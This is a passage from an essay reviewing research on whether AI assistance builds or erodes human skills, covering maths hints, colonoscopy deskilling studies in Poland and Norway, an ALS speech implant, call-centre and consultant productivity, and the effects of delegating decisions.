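Hints and examples can also build skill. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get maths hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the gains from the two kinds of hints did not differ significantly.

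Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, even though they put in less effort. This is evidence against the view that learning always requires struggle. In a second experiment, people who saw a cover letter written by AI but could not edit it did just as well later as those who had used the tool. This suggests that the tool helped by giving people a good example to learn from, which a teacher could also have provided.

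A company could use these findings to design Anna's assistant to explain an investment before recommending it, or to show her a good letter to a landlord and let her write the next one. But good results would not show whether she was learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) notes that two competitive programmers can submit equally good work with AI although only one has acquired the skill. The study followed 10,419 users of an online practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked the site's records to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI alongside practice and excludes those who use it instead of practice, though observational data can't prove it.

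### Doctors after months of AI

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and involved people learning something new. Research on colonoscopy provides evidence about trained professionals over months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while using such software.

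Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The results cover 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures.

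The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the same time. The review's search found no other direct evidence that AI had made doctors worse at working unaided.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide. For the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. After the AI was removed, the rate was 36.3 percent, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors stayed at about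 27 or 28 percent throughout.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people have to manage alone again. If so, Ruth might recover her cooking if her meal service stopped, but the finding is less reassuring for people whose AI is absent only occasionally. The Norwegian trial also included few doctors, some of whom did very few procedures in the last phase. Its results for the experienced group are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

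### People who can do more

Testing people without AI leaves out what they gain from having it, and for some disabled people that gain is very large. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a 45-year-old man whose ALS had made his speech very hard to understand. Electrodes in his brain recorded his attempts to speak, and machine-learning software turned them into words. Over about eight months, the system got 97.5 percent of the words right from a 125,000-word vocabulary, and he used it for more than 248 hours of conversation.

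This is a single patient, but no control group is needed to see that he can do something he couldn't do before. The device also passes the test of what remains if the helper stops, because if it failed he would lose a great deal but speak no worse than if he had never had it. An evaluator who measured only unaided ability would record no benefit, so a capability standard has to count what people can do with their tools as well as without them.

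Novices often gain more than experts. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI, while their experienced colleagues did not. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that call centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems on average, and that the least experienced improved most. They also found that when the software failed, workers who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, so some of them had learned from its suggestions.

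In other jobs, people have the new ability only while they have access to the AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science tasks with AI but not after they lost access. The study's researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants gained an option without losing one, since they could not do data science before. That is a better result than Ruth got from her meal service, provided nobody relies on the consultants to do the work without the AI.

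Shen and Tamkin also mention an experiment in which small business owners in Kenya received advice from GPT-4. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, while those who were doing badly got worse. In Sen's terms, the owners had the same resource but different conversion factors, meaning that they differed in their ability to make use of it.

### If the tool never goes away

Someone might accept all the findings about lost skills but say the loss doesn't matter because AI will always be available. Sharma and colleagues defend a limited version of this view. People with satellite navigation have mostly lost the ability to find their way by the stars, but this hasn't disempowered them. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on her values.

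That is a sensible line, and under it a lot of lost skill is acceptable. Even if Ruth never cooks again, she can know what she wants and arrange her life accordingly, as long as meals remain available on terms she can accept. But many skills have uses that are easy to overlook. The Turkish students needed to know some mathematics to notice that the chatbot was wrong half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so this reason for keeping the skill is now weaker. It remains strong where people use AI for work at the edge of its abilities, or where the AI might have been designed to serve someone other than the user.

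Children have a further reason to learn things that machines do well. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* responds to the comparison between AI and calculators by arguing that a child who has not mastered fractions cannot go on to algebra. An adult who forgets fractions loses only that skill. An assistant could therefore reasonably do arithmetic for an accountant but decline to do it for a child who is still learning it.

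Anna has stopped making decisions, which is harder to excuse because she couldn't replace her AI without the ability to make them. The experiments closest to her case measured how readily people gave up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests two reasons why AI might make people less persistent. The first is that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, ordinary effort feels slow, and each task they hand over makes it more tempting to hand over the next. The second is that they get fewer chances to discover what they can do, so they may give up on things they could have managed.

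If the same happened with decisions about work, money and family, Anna could lose the will to take back control before she lost the ability. Nobody has tested this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments measuring what people learn involve few participants, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they learn. It does not claim that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale. To test the effect on decisions, researchers could give some volunteers an assistant that manages their household for a year and others one that only explains the options. Afterwards, both groups would choose an insurance policy or contest a bill without AI. The researchers would need to record who did well and who asked for the assistant back before trying.
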